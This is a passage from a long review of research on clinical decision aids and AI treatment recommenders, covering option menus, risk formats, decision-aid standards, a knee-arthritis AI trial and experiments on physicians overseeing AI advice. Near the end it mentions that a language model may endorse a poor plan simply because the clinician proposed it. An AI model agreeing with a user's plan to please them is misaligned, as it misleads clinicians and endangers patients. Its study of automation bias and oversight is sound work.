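| Roswarski and Murray (2006) | 192 in Indiana | 54.5% | 56.0% |
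| Altinger and colleagues (2025) | 402 across the US | 57.5% | 67.8% |

Roswarski and Murray, in *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, found that having two drugs to consider instead of one had no overall effect on whether physicians put off prescribing. The title refers to a difference between subgroups. Among physicians who did not supervise medical students, 33% put off prescribing when they had one drug to consider and 63% when they had two, while supervisors were slightly less likely to put it off when they had two. This difference is weak evidence because there was no overall effect, and it could easily be due to chance.

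Altinger, Maher and colleagues, in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, found the opposite of the 1995 result. Physicians judged two cases online in May 2024. In one, a patient with chronic back pain asks for another three-day supply of the opioid oxycodone. When the physician starts the order, an alert suggests one, two, three or four anti-inflammatory drugs instead. The share of physicians who switched was 30.5% with one suggested drug, 55.2% with two, 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four. Across both cases, physicians chose an alternative to the current plan in 44% of decisions when they were offered one and in 62% when they were offered two or more.

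Altinger and colleagues report the 1995 result as a fall from 47% to 28% in the share choosing an alternative. According to the original abstract, the figures are the share who started no drug, which rose by the same 19 points, from 28% with one drug on offer to 47% with two.

Careless answers probably don't explain the new result. Physicians who picked at random would choose an anti-inflammatory half the time with one on the list, two-thirds of the time with two and four-fifths of the time with four, but the actual share was about the same with two as with four. Each of the three groups had fewer than 70 physicians, so the experiment could have missed a moderate change between two anti-inflammatories and four.

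Women made up 58% of the group with one alternative and 41% of the other group. Random assignment rarely produces a gap that large, and the main analysis did not adjust for it. The researchers dropped 49 physicians after randomization for answering too quickly or failing attention checks, which may have contributed to the imbalance. But even if men and women differed by 50 percentage points in how often they switched, the imbalance would account for less than 9 points of the 26-point difference between the groups in the opioid case.

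It is unclear why the hip case gave three different answers. Altinger and colleagues stated the dose and frequency of each drug, and told physicians to assume that the options cost the same and that there was no single right answer. A physician who knows that two drugs are equally good can choose either, but in 1995 a physician may have wondered which was better, and that doubt could have made a plain referral more attractive. Altinger and colleagues also suggest that physicians now know more about good care for hip arthritis. Whatever the reason, the 1995 finding is no longer a sound basis for limiting software to one recommendation.

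The newer experiment doesn't show that longer lists lead to better care either. Its designers wrote both cases so that it was reasonable either to keep the current plan or to change it, which means a higher rate of switching isn't an improvement in itself. All the alternatives were anti-inflammatory drugs with similar benefits and harms. The researchers left out exercise to isolate the effect of the number of options. A treatment recommender for the knee would list surgery, exercise and an injection, which differ in almost every way a patient could care about. None of these three studies gave participants a list like that.

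### How the layout of a menu steers physicians

Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians simplify a list by sorting it into groups, here "anti-inflammatory" and "not anti-inflammatory". When most of the entries belong to one group, that group stands out, and physicians may infer that whoever wrote the list favors it. Listing two anti-inflammatories beside one opioid would then implicitly recommend an anti-inflammatory. This would explain why a second drug made such a difference and a fourth made none, since one extra entry is enough to put the opioid in the minority. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

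*Nudging Physician Prescription Decisions by Partitioning the Order Set* (Tannenbaum, Doctor and colleagues, 2015) reports a small experiment in which 84 primary care providers in the Chicago area chose treatments for seven cases of acute respiratory infection. The menu always held the same treatments, but they were grouped in two ways. In one version, each over-the-counter remedy had its own line and the prescription drugs shared one. The other version reversed this. For patients who needed an antibiotic, the researchers varied the grouping of narrow-spectrum and broad-spectrum drugs in the same way. Providers chose the more aggressive treatments 11.5 percentage points less often when those treatments shared a line. The confidence interval is 2.9 to 20.1 points, so the effect could be slight or very large.

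No treatment was missing in either version, so counting the options on a screen does not show whether they are presented fairly. A knee recommender could list total, partial and robot-assisted replacement on separate lines and exercise therapy on a fourth. A regulator would see four options, but a surgeon might take the three surgical entries as support for operating. Grouping by kind of treatment would be easier to defend, with one line for surgery, one for exercise, and the details under each. Both experiments used invented patients, and surgeons may pay less attention to how options are listed when a real patient is in the room and can object.

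### One risk in several formats

Patients face a different difficulty, which is judging how large a benefit or harm is. Suppose 4 in 100 people like our patient would have a stroke over the next five years, and a drug lowers this to 3 in 100. Every line in the following table is true.

| Format | What the patient reads |
|---|---|
| Relative risk | The drug cuts the risk of a stroke by 25% |
| Absolute risk | The drug lowers the risk by 1 percentage point |
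| Two frequencies | 3 in 100 have a stroke instead of 4 in 100 |
| People helped | 1 person avoids a stroke for every 100 treated |
| Gain frame | 97 in 100 avoid a stroke instead of 96 in 100 |
| 1 in X | The risk is 1 in 33 instead of 1 in 25 |

The relative reduction is the difference divided by the starting risk, (4 − 3) / 4 = 25%. It would also be 25% if the drug lowered the risk from 40 in 100 to 30 in 100, or from 4 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, but the drug would help ten people per 100 treated in the first case and one per 10,000 in the second. A patient who reads only "25%" can't tell which of these drugs she is being offered. Giving the benefit and the harm in different formats is worse. If the same drug also causes serious bleeding in one extra person per 100, a leaflet could state that it "cuts strokes by 25%" and "raises the risk of bleeding by 1 percentage point". The benefit then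 looks far larger than the harm, although each affects one person in 100.

Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 101 studies of how people judge the difference between two probabilities. They rate the evidence that people think a treatment works better when they read the relative difference as strong, although for numerical formats this rating rests on only two findings, which agree. Relative differences also make people more likely to say they would take up a treatment.

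Those studies measured how large the effect seemed to readers, not whether they judged it correctly. The case against using relative risk alone therefore depends partly on the arithmetic above. Relative risk alone makes the benefit seem larger and omits the number a patient would need to correct that impression.

Designers can still influence readers when they present absolute risks. Readers worried less about a side effect when researchers gave the usual risk and the extra risk separately ("10 in 100 people have this anyway, and the drug adds 3") than when they gave two totals ("10 in 100 without the drug, 13 in 100 with it"). Both statements are complete and honest, but the separate version shows which part of the risk comes from the drug.

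### Frequencies and icon arrays

Many guides recommend natural frequencies, usually meaning phrases such as "3 out of 100 people like you". The review *Beyond Fracture Probability* finds that people understand such phrases more easily than percentages. Benda and colleagues use the term only for a set of counts that come from the same group of people and let a reader work out one probability from several others.

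Natural frequencies can make warnings from predictive software easier to understand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of patients do badly after knee surgery, and that a program warns 60% of them but also 20% of the patients who do well. Most people can't tell from these percentages how likely a patient with a warning is to do badly. In natural frequencies, 20 of 100 patients do badly and 12 of them get a warning, while 80 do well and 16 of them get one too. A surgeon could quickly explain to a patient that 12 of the 28 patients with warnings, or 43%, do badly.

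An icon array is a grid of small figures, usually 100, with the affected people in a different color. For the stroke example, one grid would have four colored figures and the other three. The uncolored figures are essential because they show the rest of the group. Benda and colleagues found five experiments in which a difference looked bigger when the graphic showed only the affected people than when it showed the whole group. A row of four figures above a row of three looks like a drop of a quarter, so this kind of graphic has the same drawback as the relative risk.

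People tend to prefer bar charts to icon arrays for comparing risks, but their preferences are a poor guide to which format to use. Pictures may also add little to a clear text. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* compared several carefully designed formats for showing survival rates and side effects of breast cancer treatment, and the women understood them about equally well. Women with low health literacy understood the survival rates less well in every format. Yet when a graphic showed the chances of side effects without describing what the side effects were, they felt better informed than women with high health literacy. Asking patients only whether they feel informed can therefore miss gaps in their understanding.

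### Gain and loss frames

A probability can be framed as a gain (the chance of a good outcome) or a loss (the chance of a bad one). Ancker, Benda and colleagues report in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that this framing, anecdotes and the "1 in X" format all affect how people perceive a probability. They find much stronger evidence that formats change perceptions than that formats change behavior.

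Physicians may be less susceptible to framing than patients, at least in some cases. In the dissertation *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski described surgery and radiation for lung cancer to 190 physicians and 145 psychology students, and gave them life expectancy as well as the chances of survival. The frame affected the students' choices but not the physicians'. In another case, the frame did affect the physicians' choices when the patients had hemophilia, but not when they used intravenous drugs. A surgeon who isn't influenced by the wording on the screen may not notice that it influences the patient.

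The usual remedy for framing effects is to give both frames, as in "97 in 100 avoid a stroke and 3 in 100 have one". This adds one line per outcome. It can't correct for a bad choice of outcomes. For example, giving five-year survival in both frames doesn't tell patients anything about pain.

### Uncertainty, and what the standards require

How to tell patients that a number might be wrong is the most important question for predictive software and the least studied. Benda and colleagues found no studies of how showing uncertainty affects people's judgments of a treatment effect. Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, compared 35 recommendations for decision aids with 1,119 findings from 316 papers. They found strong support for using icon arrays and consistent denominators, and for avoiding relative risks, the "1 in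 X" format and vague words such as "rare". Support was weaker for adding context, such as the risk of other diseases, and for using labels such as "high risk". No evidence contradicted a recommendation, but on uncertainty they could only call for more research.

The current standards for decision aids reflect this gap. Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, describe criteria that 202 people from 26 countries voted on, among them patients, clinicians, researchers and policy makers. The criteria have three levels:

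- **Qualifying criteria** define what counts as a decision aid. It must state the decision, list the options (including "wait and see" where relevant), and describe their benefits and harms. It must also ask patients what matters most to them or describe what the outcomes are like to live with.
- **Essential criteria** reduce the risk of harmful bias. They include balanced presentation, use of the best available evidence, involvement of future users in the design, and a clear statement of who paid.
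- **Enhancing criteria** are desirable. They include nearly all the advice on numbers, such as using event rates for a defined group and period, the same denominator and time frame throughout, both frames, and graphics that show the whole group.

The 2025 update moved the description of uncertainty from the essential level to the enhancing level. That may be reasonable for a leaflet based on large trials, but it seems too lenient for a recommender that predicts one patient's result. A range such as "3 in 100, but possibly 1 to 7" can show the patient that there are few data, but not that the software was developed without any data from patients like her. Consent law may require physicians to give patients this information even though researchers don't yet know the best way to phrase it.

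A tool can qualify as a decision aid under these criteria without giving any numbers. This allows aids about treatments with little evidence, but it also allows the lopsided comparison in Joint Insights, the knee program. One could argue that this comparison fails the essential criterion of balance. The standard calls for neutral and complete presentation but does not address software that can predict the results of only one option.

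### Decision aids in 209 trials

Trials of complete decision aids test whether components such as formats and lists, used together, lead to better decisions for real patients. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review, combined 209 randomized trials covering 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. Nine trials concerned joint replacement. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information, an unrelated leaflet or nothing.

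| Outcome | Result with a decision aid | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Choice matches the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | High |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 58 | High |
| Being unclear about one's values | 7.9 points lower | 55 | High |
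| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 | High |

The strongest results are for patients' knowledge and participation, which informed consent and shared decision-making require. The outcome in the first row comes closest to measuring whether patients got the treatment that suits them, but the certainty of that evidence is only moderate. Its ratio of 1.75 is also relative, so it could reflect a rise from 20% to 35% of patients or one from 40% to 70%, which is twice as large in absolute terms.

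Decision aids add little time to consultations. Consultations lasted 1.5 minutes longer on average when clinicians used the aids during them, but their length did not differ reliably when patients used the aids beforehand, although that second result comes from only 420 people.

The Cochrane review found high-certainty evidence that patients who used decision aids regretted their choices neither more nor less than other patients, even though they understood more and took a larger part in the decision. Regret may depend mainly on how the treatment turned out, which a decision aid can't control. The review calls for more studies of whether patients keep to the option they chose and how decision aids affect costs.

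The reports on 161 of the trials did not make clear whether participants and staff knew who had received the aid, and the reviewers rated 34 trials at high risk of bias on at least one point. The reviewers searched for trials up to March 2022, so they missed nearly all recent work on aids with AI predictions. Cochrane promises further updates in the news item *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, but the January 2024 version is still the latest.

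Stacey, Carley and colleagues (2025) later analyzed 149 of the same trials in *The Effect of Patient Decision Aid Attributes on Patient Outcomes* to find out which features of an aid affect outcomes. Leaving out probabilities lowered knowledge scores by about 4 points but made no difference to other outcomes. Aids that patients used before the consultation led to better knowledge than aids used during it. Aids that asked patients to rate what mattered to them did no better than aids that only described the options well enough for patients to weigh them on their own.

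These comparisons are indirect. No trial compared the same aid with and without probabilities, so the researchers compared how far each kind had outperformed usual care in separate trials. Aids with probabilities may also have been better in other ways. *Effects of patient decision aids used pre-consult or in-consult on patient-clinician communication* (Knudsen, Søndergaard and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no study that directly compared using aids before the consultation with using them during it.

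### The trial of an AI decision aid for knee arthritis

The trial most relevant to treatment recommenders is by Jayakumar and colleagues at the clinic in Austin. Between February 2021 and November 2022, they randomly assigned patients with advanced knee osteoarthritis to two groups. The education group read about the disease and its treatments and took a four-question test. The other group did the same, then answered the questions about their preferences and received a report with the model's predictions for surgery. The patient and surgeon went through the report before the consultation. As described earlier, the model ranks patients only moderately well.

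The analysis covered 101 patients who used the full program and 100 who had education only. The main outcome was the quality of the decision process, scored from 0 to 100 using patients' answers to five questions. These covered, for example, whether the surgeon offered a choice, discussed the pros and cons of each treatment and asked what the patient wanted.

| Outcome | Full program | Education only | P value |
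|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decision process score (main outcome) | 84.4 | 71.4 | 0.001 |
| Decisional conflict (lower is better) | 1.0 | 3.3 | 0.003 |
| Received the treatment they preferred | 91% | 76% | 0.004 |
| Regret at 3 months (lower is better) | 22.4 | 25.9 | 0.29 |
| Regret at 6–9 months | 18.2 | 27.2 | 0.005 |
| Knee score at 3 months (higher is better) | 51.4 | 48.3 | 0.43 |
| Knee score at 6–9 months | 69.5 | 47.0 | <0.001 |
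| Shared decision-making score | 25.6 | 25.0 | 0.12 |
| Patient satisfaction | 9.7 | 9.5 | 0.20 |
| Surgeon satisfaction | 9.2 | 9.1 | 0.36 |
| Length of consultation, minutes | 24.0 | 22.5 | 0.36 |
| Had a knee replacement | 24.8% | 15.0% | 0.11 |

Testing many outcomes makes a false positive more likely. The article states in one place that the researchers corrected for this and in another that they did not. The same five results are significant with or without the correction the article names, though the result for regret is only narrowly significant with it.

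Some of the null results are due as much to the measures as to the program. On the shared decision-making questionnaire, 59% of the education group already gave the highest possible score, which left little room for improvement. Satisfaction was above 9 out of 10 in both groups.

The trial did not measure whether the program helped patients understand their options better. The researchers left out the knowledge part of the questionnaire because its items dealt mostly with surgery and 19 more questions would have burdened the patients. But some of the firmest effects in the Cochrane review were on knowledge, which is central to informed consent. A patient can report that her surgeon discussed everything and still misunderstand what an 80% chance of benefit means.

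### How far to trust the results

Everyone involved knew which group each patient was in. This is hard to avoid, since a surgeon has to know about a report to discuss it, but it matters here because the outcomes that improved were mostly patients' own ratings. Two surgeons, both authors of the article, saw all the patients. One of them, Kevin Bozic, and the lead author, Prakash Jayakumar, helped develop the program. Neither has a personal financial interest in it, though their university has a royalty agreement with OM1. A surgeon who believes in a tool may explain more, ask more and listen longer when using it, and the main outcome is based on patients' answers about those things. Patients had also just answered the program's questions about their preferences, which may have made them more likely to report that somebody had asked about them.

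The groups differed in education despite randomization. In the full-program group, 28% had an advanced degree and 15% a college education, compared with 14% and 39% in the other group. It is unclear in which direction this would bias the results.

The setting was also unusual. The clinic offers physiotherapy, help with weight loss and behavioral therapy in the same building, so patients who decided against surgery could get other treatment there. The same report might lead to a different conversation at a center that mainly replaces joints. The trial lasted long enough to capture most of the recovery from an operation, and nearly all patients gave a knee score at 6–9 months, but it can't show whether the benefit lasts for years.

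The knee scores at 6–9 months need the most caution. Patients who used the full program had gained about 32 points since the start, and the others about 10. The article defines a gain of more than 20 as a substantial benefit, so if the program caused the 22-point gap, a better conversation at one appointment helped about as much as an effective treatment. Extra operations can't explain the gap. The full-program group had about 10 more per 100 patients, so each would have had to add more than 200 points on a 100-point scale. Better selection of patients for surgery can't explain much of it either, because patients in that group who had no operation did about as well as those who had one.

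Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that patients who took part in the decision were more engaged, had more realistic expectations and followed their treatment plans more closely. That is possible, but they did not measure adherence. Patients may also have rated their own knees more favorably because they knew they had received the special program. Their earlier, smaller trial of the same program found better knee function at three months, but the larger trial found no such improvement at that point. They also describe two Canadian trials of another aid that gives individual predictions. In the first, the aid improved decision quality, mainly by increasing patients' knowledge. The second found no clear benefit for regret, satisfaction or quality of life. Until an independent group repeats the knee result, it is better to treat it as unexplained.

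### Predictions or preference questions?

Even if the better decision scores are real, we can't tell from this trial whether AI caused them. The full-program group received preference questions, personal predictions and printed material for the discussion, and the education group received none of these. Any one of them could have produced the whole difference. For example, if the surgeon had seen on paper that our patient could not take weeks off to recover, that might have improved the conversation more than any probability of benefit.

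The analysis by Stacey, Carley and colleagues doesn't support either explanation over the other. Across many decision aids, including probabilities improved knowledge a little, and explicit preference questions did no better than careful descriptions. But most of those probabilities were presumably averages for broad groups, and the outcomes differed from the main outcome in Austin.

A trial could separate the effects of preference questions and predictions by comparing four groups: education alone, education with preference questions, education with predictions, and education with both. A fifth group could receive the average results of surgery instead of personal predictions. If those patients decided as well as patients given personal predictions, a clinic could use a printed sheet without processing anyone's record, and patients who refuse AI involvement could use it too.

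The difference in operation rates, 24.8% versus 15.0%, was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out an effect. The data are compatible with both no effect and an increase of about 20 percentage points. Jayakumar and colleagues note that some earlier decision aids led to more surgery, perhaps because many lacked an explicit option to wait and see. A larger trial should test whether their program draws patients towards surgery, the only option for which it gives a numerical prediction.

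## Experiments on physicians as final decision-makers

Most plans for treatment recommenders give physicians the final say, on the assumption that they will catch the software's mistakes. But the software can help only if physicians also accept its good advice. Researchers have tested how well physicians do both, often using sepsis as the illness, because physicians must keep adjusting its treatment and often disagree about the doses.

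### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 intensive care physicians to treat six simulated patients each in a mock ward at Imperial College London. The room held a mannequin, a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse. For each patient, the physician chose hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician then saw a recommendation on a screen, chose again, and said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, without using an AI, and gave each physician four safe ones and two unsafe ones.

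Physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The article's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure also counts cases where physicians asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Festor and colleagues expect the senior colleague would most likely have rejected the advice. That is plausible, but no senior colleague took part, and in practice one may be busy. If these requests are not counted as stops, 13 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

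Physicians would probably do worse than 83% in practice. "Unsafe" meant an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a sharp increase in noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. A dose 20% too high would be harder to spot, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may inflate the result. It also helped that the physicians had no time pressure, had already chosen their own doses, and knew that nobody had yet tested the system in live care. Being asked about stopping the machine may also have made them more alert.

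A physician who stops a recommendation may still have been influenced by it. Physicians changed their doses in 46% of the trials after seeing the advice. The researchers measured what fraction of the distance from their first dose to the recommended dose each physician moved, and this fraction did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. In an invented example, a physician first chooses 0.10 units of noradrenaline, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.20. The physician has moved a quarter of the way to the recommended dose and doubled their own, but would still count as having caught the error if they said they would stop the machine. The physicians who moved most towards unsafe advice also tended to ask for senior help, which would limit the harm.

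Most recommendations from a usable system would be safe, so physicians could stop more safe recommendations than unsafe ones. If 100 of every 1,000 were unsafe, physicians who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop 83 of those and 29% of the 900 safe ones, or 261. About three in four overrides would then be of safe recommendations, so a hospital could not judge its physicians' vigilance by counting overrides. Rejecting safe recommendations need not hurt patients, since a physician who rejects one safe dose may give another. The physicians' own first choices varied widely even though they had the same information, and nobody knows the ideal dose for an individual patient with sepsis.

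Junior physicians requested a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%). In one unsafe scenario per physician, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. The nurse persuaded two physicians, both junior, to accept a recommendation they had wanted to stop.

### Errors that show only across many patients

Physicians did much worse when no single recommendation looked wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 223 physicians took part in one of two online experiments about an invented disease. Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

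Patients' labels did not affect their recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| Experiment and measure | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct rating |
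|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drug works: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug works: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Drug useless: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, patients falsely labeled less sensitive to the drug received it about 34 percentage points less often. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the label led to about 17 fewer recoveries per 100 of these patients. In the second experiment, physicians believed that the classification was valid and that a worthless treatment worked.

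Vinas and colleagues stress that the evidence against the labels was available, but physicians could get half of it only by withholding the drug. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated, too few to learn much about recovery without the drug. The ratings for these patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients. Physicians may have reported that rate without considering how many would have recovered anyway.

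The physicians had some reason to defer to the label. They knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and had not heard that the AI was experimental. Physicians also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring may have been sensible under such uncertainty, but argue that seeing 60 outcomes should at least have changed the physicians' opinion of the drug.

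The two tasks differ in what physicians could check the advice against. An intensive care physician already knows that a patient with high blood pressure does not need much more of a drug that raises it. In the label experiments, physicians could check the AI only against a pattern of results that built up over many patients. Physicians with the final say may therefore catch gross errors fairly well but small, systematic ones poorly. This is an inference, since neither experiment varied only how obvious the error was. The experiments also differed in other ways. In London, for example, physicians chose a dose before seeing the advice, while in the online experiments they saw the label first.

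Errors in the knee program would probably be subtle. Suppose it overestimated the benefit of surgery by ten percentage points for patients with depression. No single report would look wrong to the surgeon, who would learn the results months later, and only for the patients who had the operation. To find the error, somebody would have to compare predictions with results across many patients, and a surgeon's right to override the program does not provide that comparison.

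Experiments also show that wrong advice worsens diagnosis, though the size of the effect varies. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 22 physicians received error-free recommendations and 22 received flawed ones. Despite their training in AI, those with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found automation bias in its purest form in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect an increase. It did make participants rely more on the AI, including when the AI was wrong.

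### Following part of a recommendation

Experiments so far have mostly treated advice as something a physician accepts or rejects. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians from one hospital system think aloud about four real patients with sepsis. The clinicians judged the first patient without AI. For the other three, they saw recommendations from a version of the AI Clinician, a well-known model that suggests doses of fluid and of vasopressors such as noradrenaline. The researchers picked moments when the model's recommendation differed from what clinicians usually did.

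Seven clinicians never let the AI affect a decision. Three either followed a recommendation fully or rejected it, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. Twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might follow the advice on fluids but not on the vasopressor, agree with a drug but not its dose, or give fluids now and keep the vasopressor for later.

When physicians accept only part of a recommendation, the result can be a plan that nobody has evaluated. Clinicians' choices fully matched the AI's in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice and in 33% when they did not, a difference of two decisions in 24. Their agreement with the majority choice of senior physicians fell from 63% to 50%. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that departed from that majority choice, only six fully matched the AI. The numbers are small and the differences are not statistically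 significant, but they suggest that advice can lead clinicians to depart from usual practice without adopting the recommended treatment. If the model's estimate applies to fluids and a vasopressor given together, it is of little use for judging a plan to give fluids now and a vasopressor in two hours. An interface could help by letting the physician enter the modified plan, then showing the estimate for it or stating that there is none.

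Clinicians often had good reasons to accept only part of the advice. Eleven of the 24 said they would want more information from the bedside, for example from raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded. The model had no access to such results. Some of its doses also seemed odd. One clinician compared 75 milliliters of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports a randomized experiment with critical care physicians. The study places treatments on a two-dimensional grid and distinguishes plans the AI mentioned, plans next to them on the grid, and all others. It can detect advice that shifts a physician to a neighboring treatment, which would be missed by recording only whether the physician accepted or rejected the advice.

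In a preference-sensitive decision, partial acceptance may be what the patient needs. If the knee patient agrees to surgery but postpones it for her husband's sake, a record that has only the options "accepted" and "overridden" can't show what she decided.

### Revising a plan after good advice

Physicians may change their first answers after consulting a language model. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, a Stanford study by Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), 50 physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk. They answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment, and could revise each answer using GPT-4, through a prepared response for the first two questions and a live chat for the others. After revision, average scores rose from 47% to 65% for physicians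 who saw a white man and from 63% to 80% for those who saw a Black woman.

Much of the gain came from one question, which only 12% of physicians initially answered correctly. The correct answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. The study randomized the patient's race and sex, but every physician received AI advice, so it offers only a before-and-after comparison for the AI. Some physicians might have improved just by reconsidering their answers. GPT-4 also received a written description of the heart tracing, including a subtle abnormality that physicians had to find for themselves, though Goh and colleagues doubt that this explains the gain. When they repeated the prompts in May 2024, GPT-4 sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days, the same wrong answer that most physicians had first given. With that advice, physicians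 who were just as willing to revise their answers might have kept the wrong one.

The improvement was similar in a study with more cases. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (November 2026), Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues reported on nine primary care physicians who wrote plans for 200 invented patients, with one physician per patient. For each patient, the physician then saw a plan from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and could revise their own. The share of plans that followed the reference guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The rise was largest for specialist cases, from 30.2% to 60.4%.

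Few revisions did harm. The rating improved for 51 plans and fell for six. Physicians added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4% of cases and dropped a required test in 3.5%. One physician rejected the AI's advice to start thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed the diagnosis. But the model's advice was mostly sound, so the low rate of harm does not show how these physicians would handle a worse model.

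The size of the gain is uncertain. Again, no group revised its plans without AI. Gemini models wrote the cases from the guidance, gave the advice and graded the plans, which could favor advice in Gemini's style. The grader agreed with physicians on 89% of AI-written plans, but Bergamaschi and colleagues did not validate it on plans written by physicians. The grader may also reward completeness. A physician who notes the next two steps and leaves the rest for a later visit loses marks that a model can earn by listing every test and referral. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect longer lists rather than better care.

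Better-controlled trials give mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a randomized trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a trial on diagnosis in which access to GPT-4 made no significant difference. Physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Both trials used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so they are better evidence of how physicians use advice than of what current models could add.

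None of these scores measures whether a plan respects the patient's wishes. Bergamaschi and colleagues note that physicians often have to depart from standard guidance because of what the patient wants. An invented patient in a written case cannot turn down an operation, and leaving the operation out of a plan to respect a refusal might count as an omission.

### Remedies and who has tested them

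One simple remedy is for physicians to record their own plan before seeing the advice. The physicians in London and Stanford and the nine in the Google study all did so, but none of those studies included a comparison group that saw the advice first. The clearest test of the order is Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, which randomly assigned trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge classroom situations before or after seeing an AI recommendation. Those who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the plan and the reasoning that experts preferred when the advice was misleading, and 0.82 times the odds when it was good. The second difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval (0.60 to 1.13) does not rule out a real reduction, so judging first may have made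 some students too attached to their own answer.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested ways for clinicians to work with AI on diagnosis, with 70 participants. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. This supports either order for overall accuracy but does not show which better protects against wrong advice.

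Physicians who write down a plan should probably not show it to the AI until the AI has given its own answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found that what clinicians tell a model can make its advice better or worse. This is a particular risk for systems that critique a physician's plan, because a language model might endorse a poor plan simply because the surgeon proposed it, and the surgeon would mistake the agreement for independent support.

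Warnings about AI errors can reduce the mistakes people make when using AI, at least among people without medical training. In the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students and online volunteers classified tissue samples by color with help from an AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. In the first experiment, participants misclassified those samples 29% of the time without a warning, 20% when they read that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct, and 13% when they read that 20% were wrong. A general warning helped in the second experiment. In the third, warned participants still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

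A warning about the average error rate does not identify which recommendations are wrong. In the first experiment, participants without a warning gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate, 22% against a true rate of 17%, but still followed its bad advice most often. The warning "this model has no data on exercise" would be more useful to the knee surgeon than "this model is wrong 20% of the time", because it identifies the part of the advice to distrust. For a preference-sensitive decision, there may be no overall error rate, since the right treatment depends on the patient. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) does report a randomized trial of a behavioral nudge with physicians, but the task was diagnosis, where a recommendation can simply be wrong.

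More direct tests of explanations on clinicians have had disappointing results. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, clinicians rated the AI as more useful and felt more confident when they saw a chart of the factors behind a recommendation, but they didn't agree with the AI more often. The displays appeared in a fixed order, so growing familiarity may explain some of the added confidence. In the London study, physicians looked at the AI screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but they paid no more attention to the explanations on it and didn't go back to the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong. Only half of these physicians provided usable eye-tracking data. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Even an explanation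 that is faithful to the model may not help a physician who can't tell whether the model's reasoning is sound.

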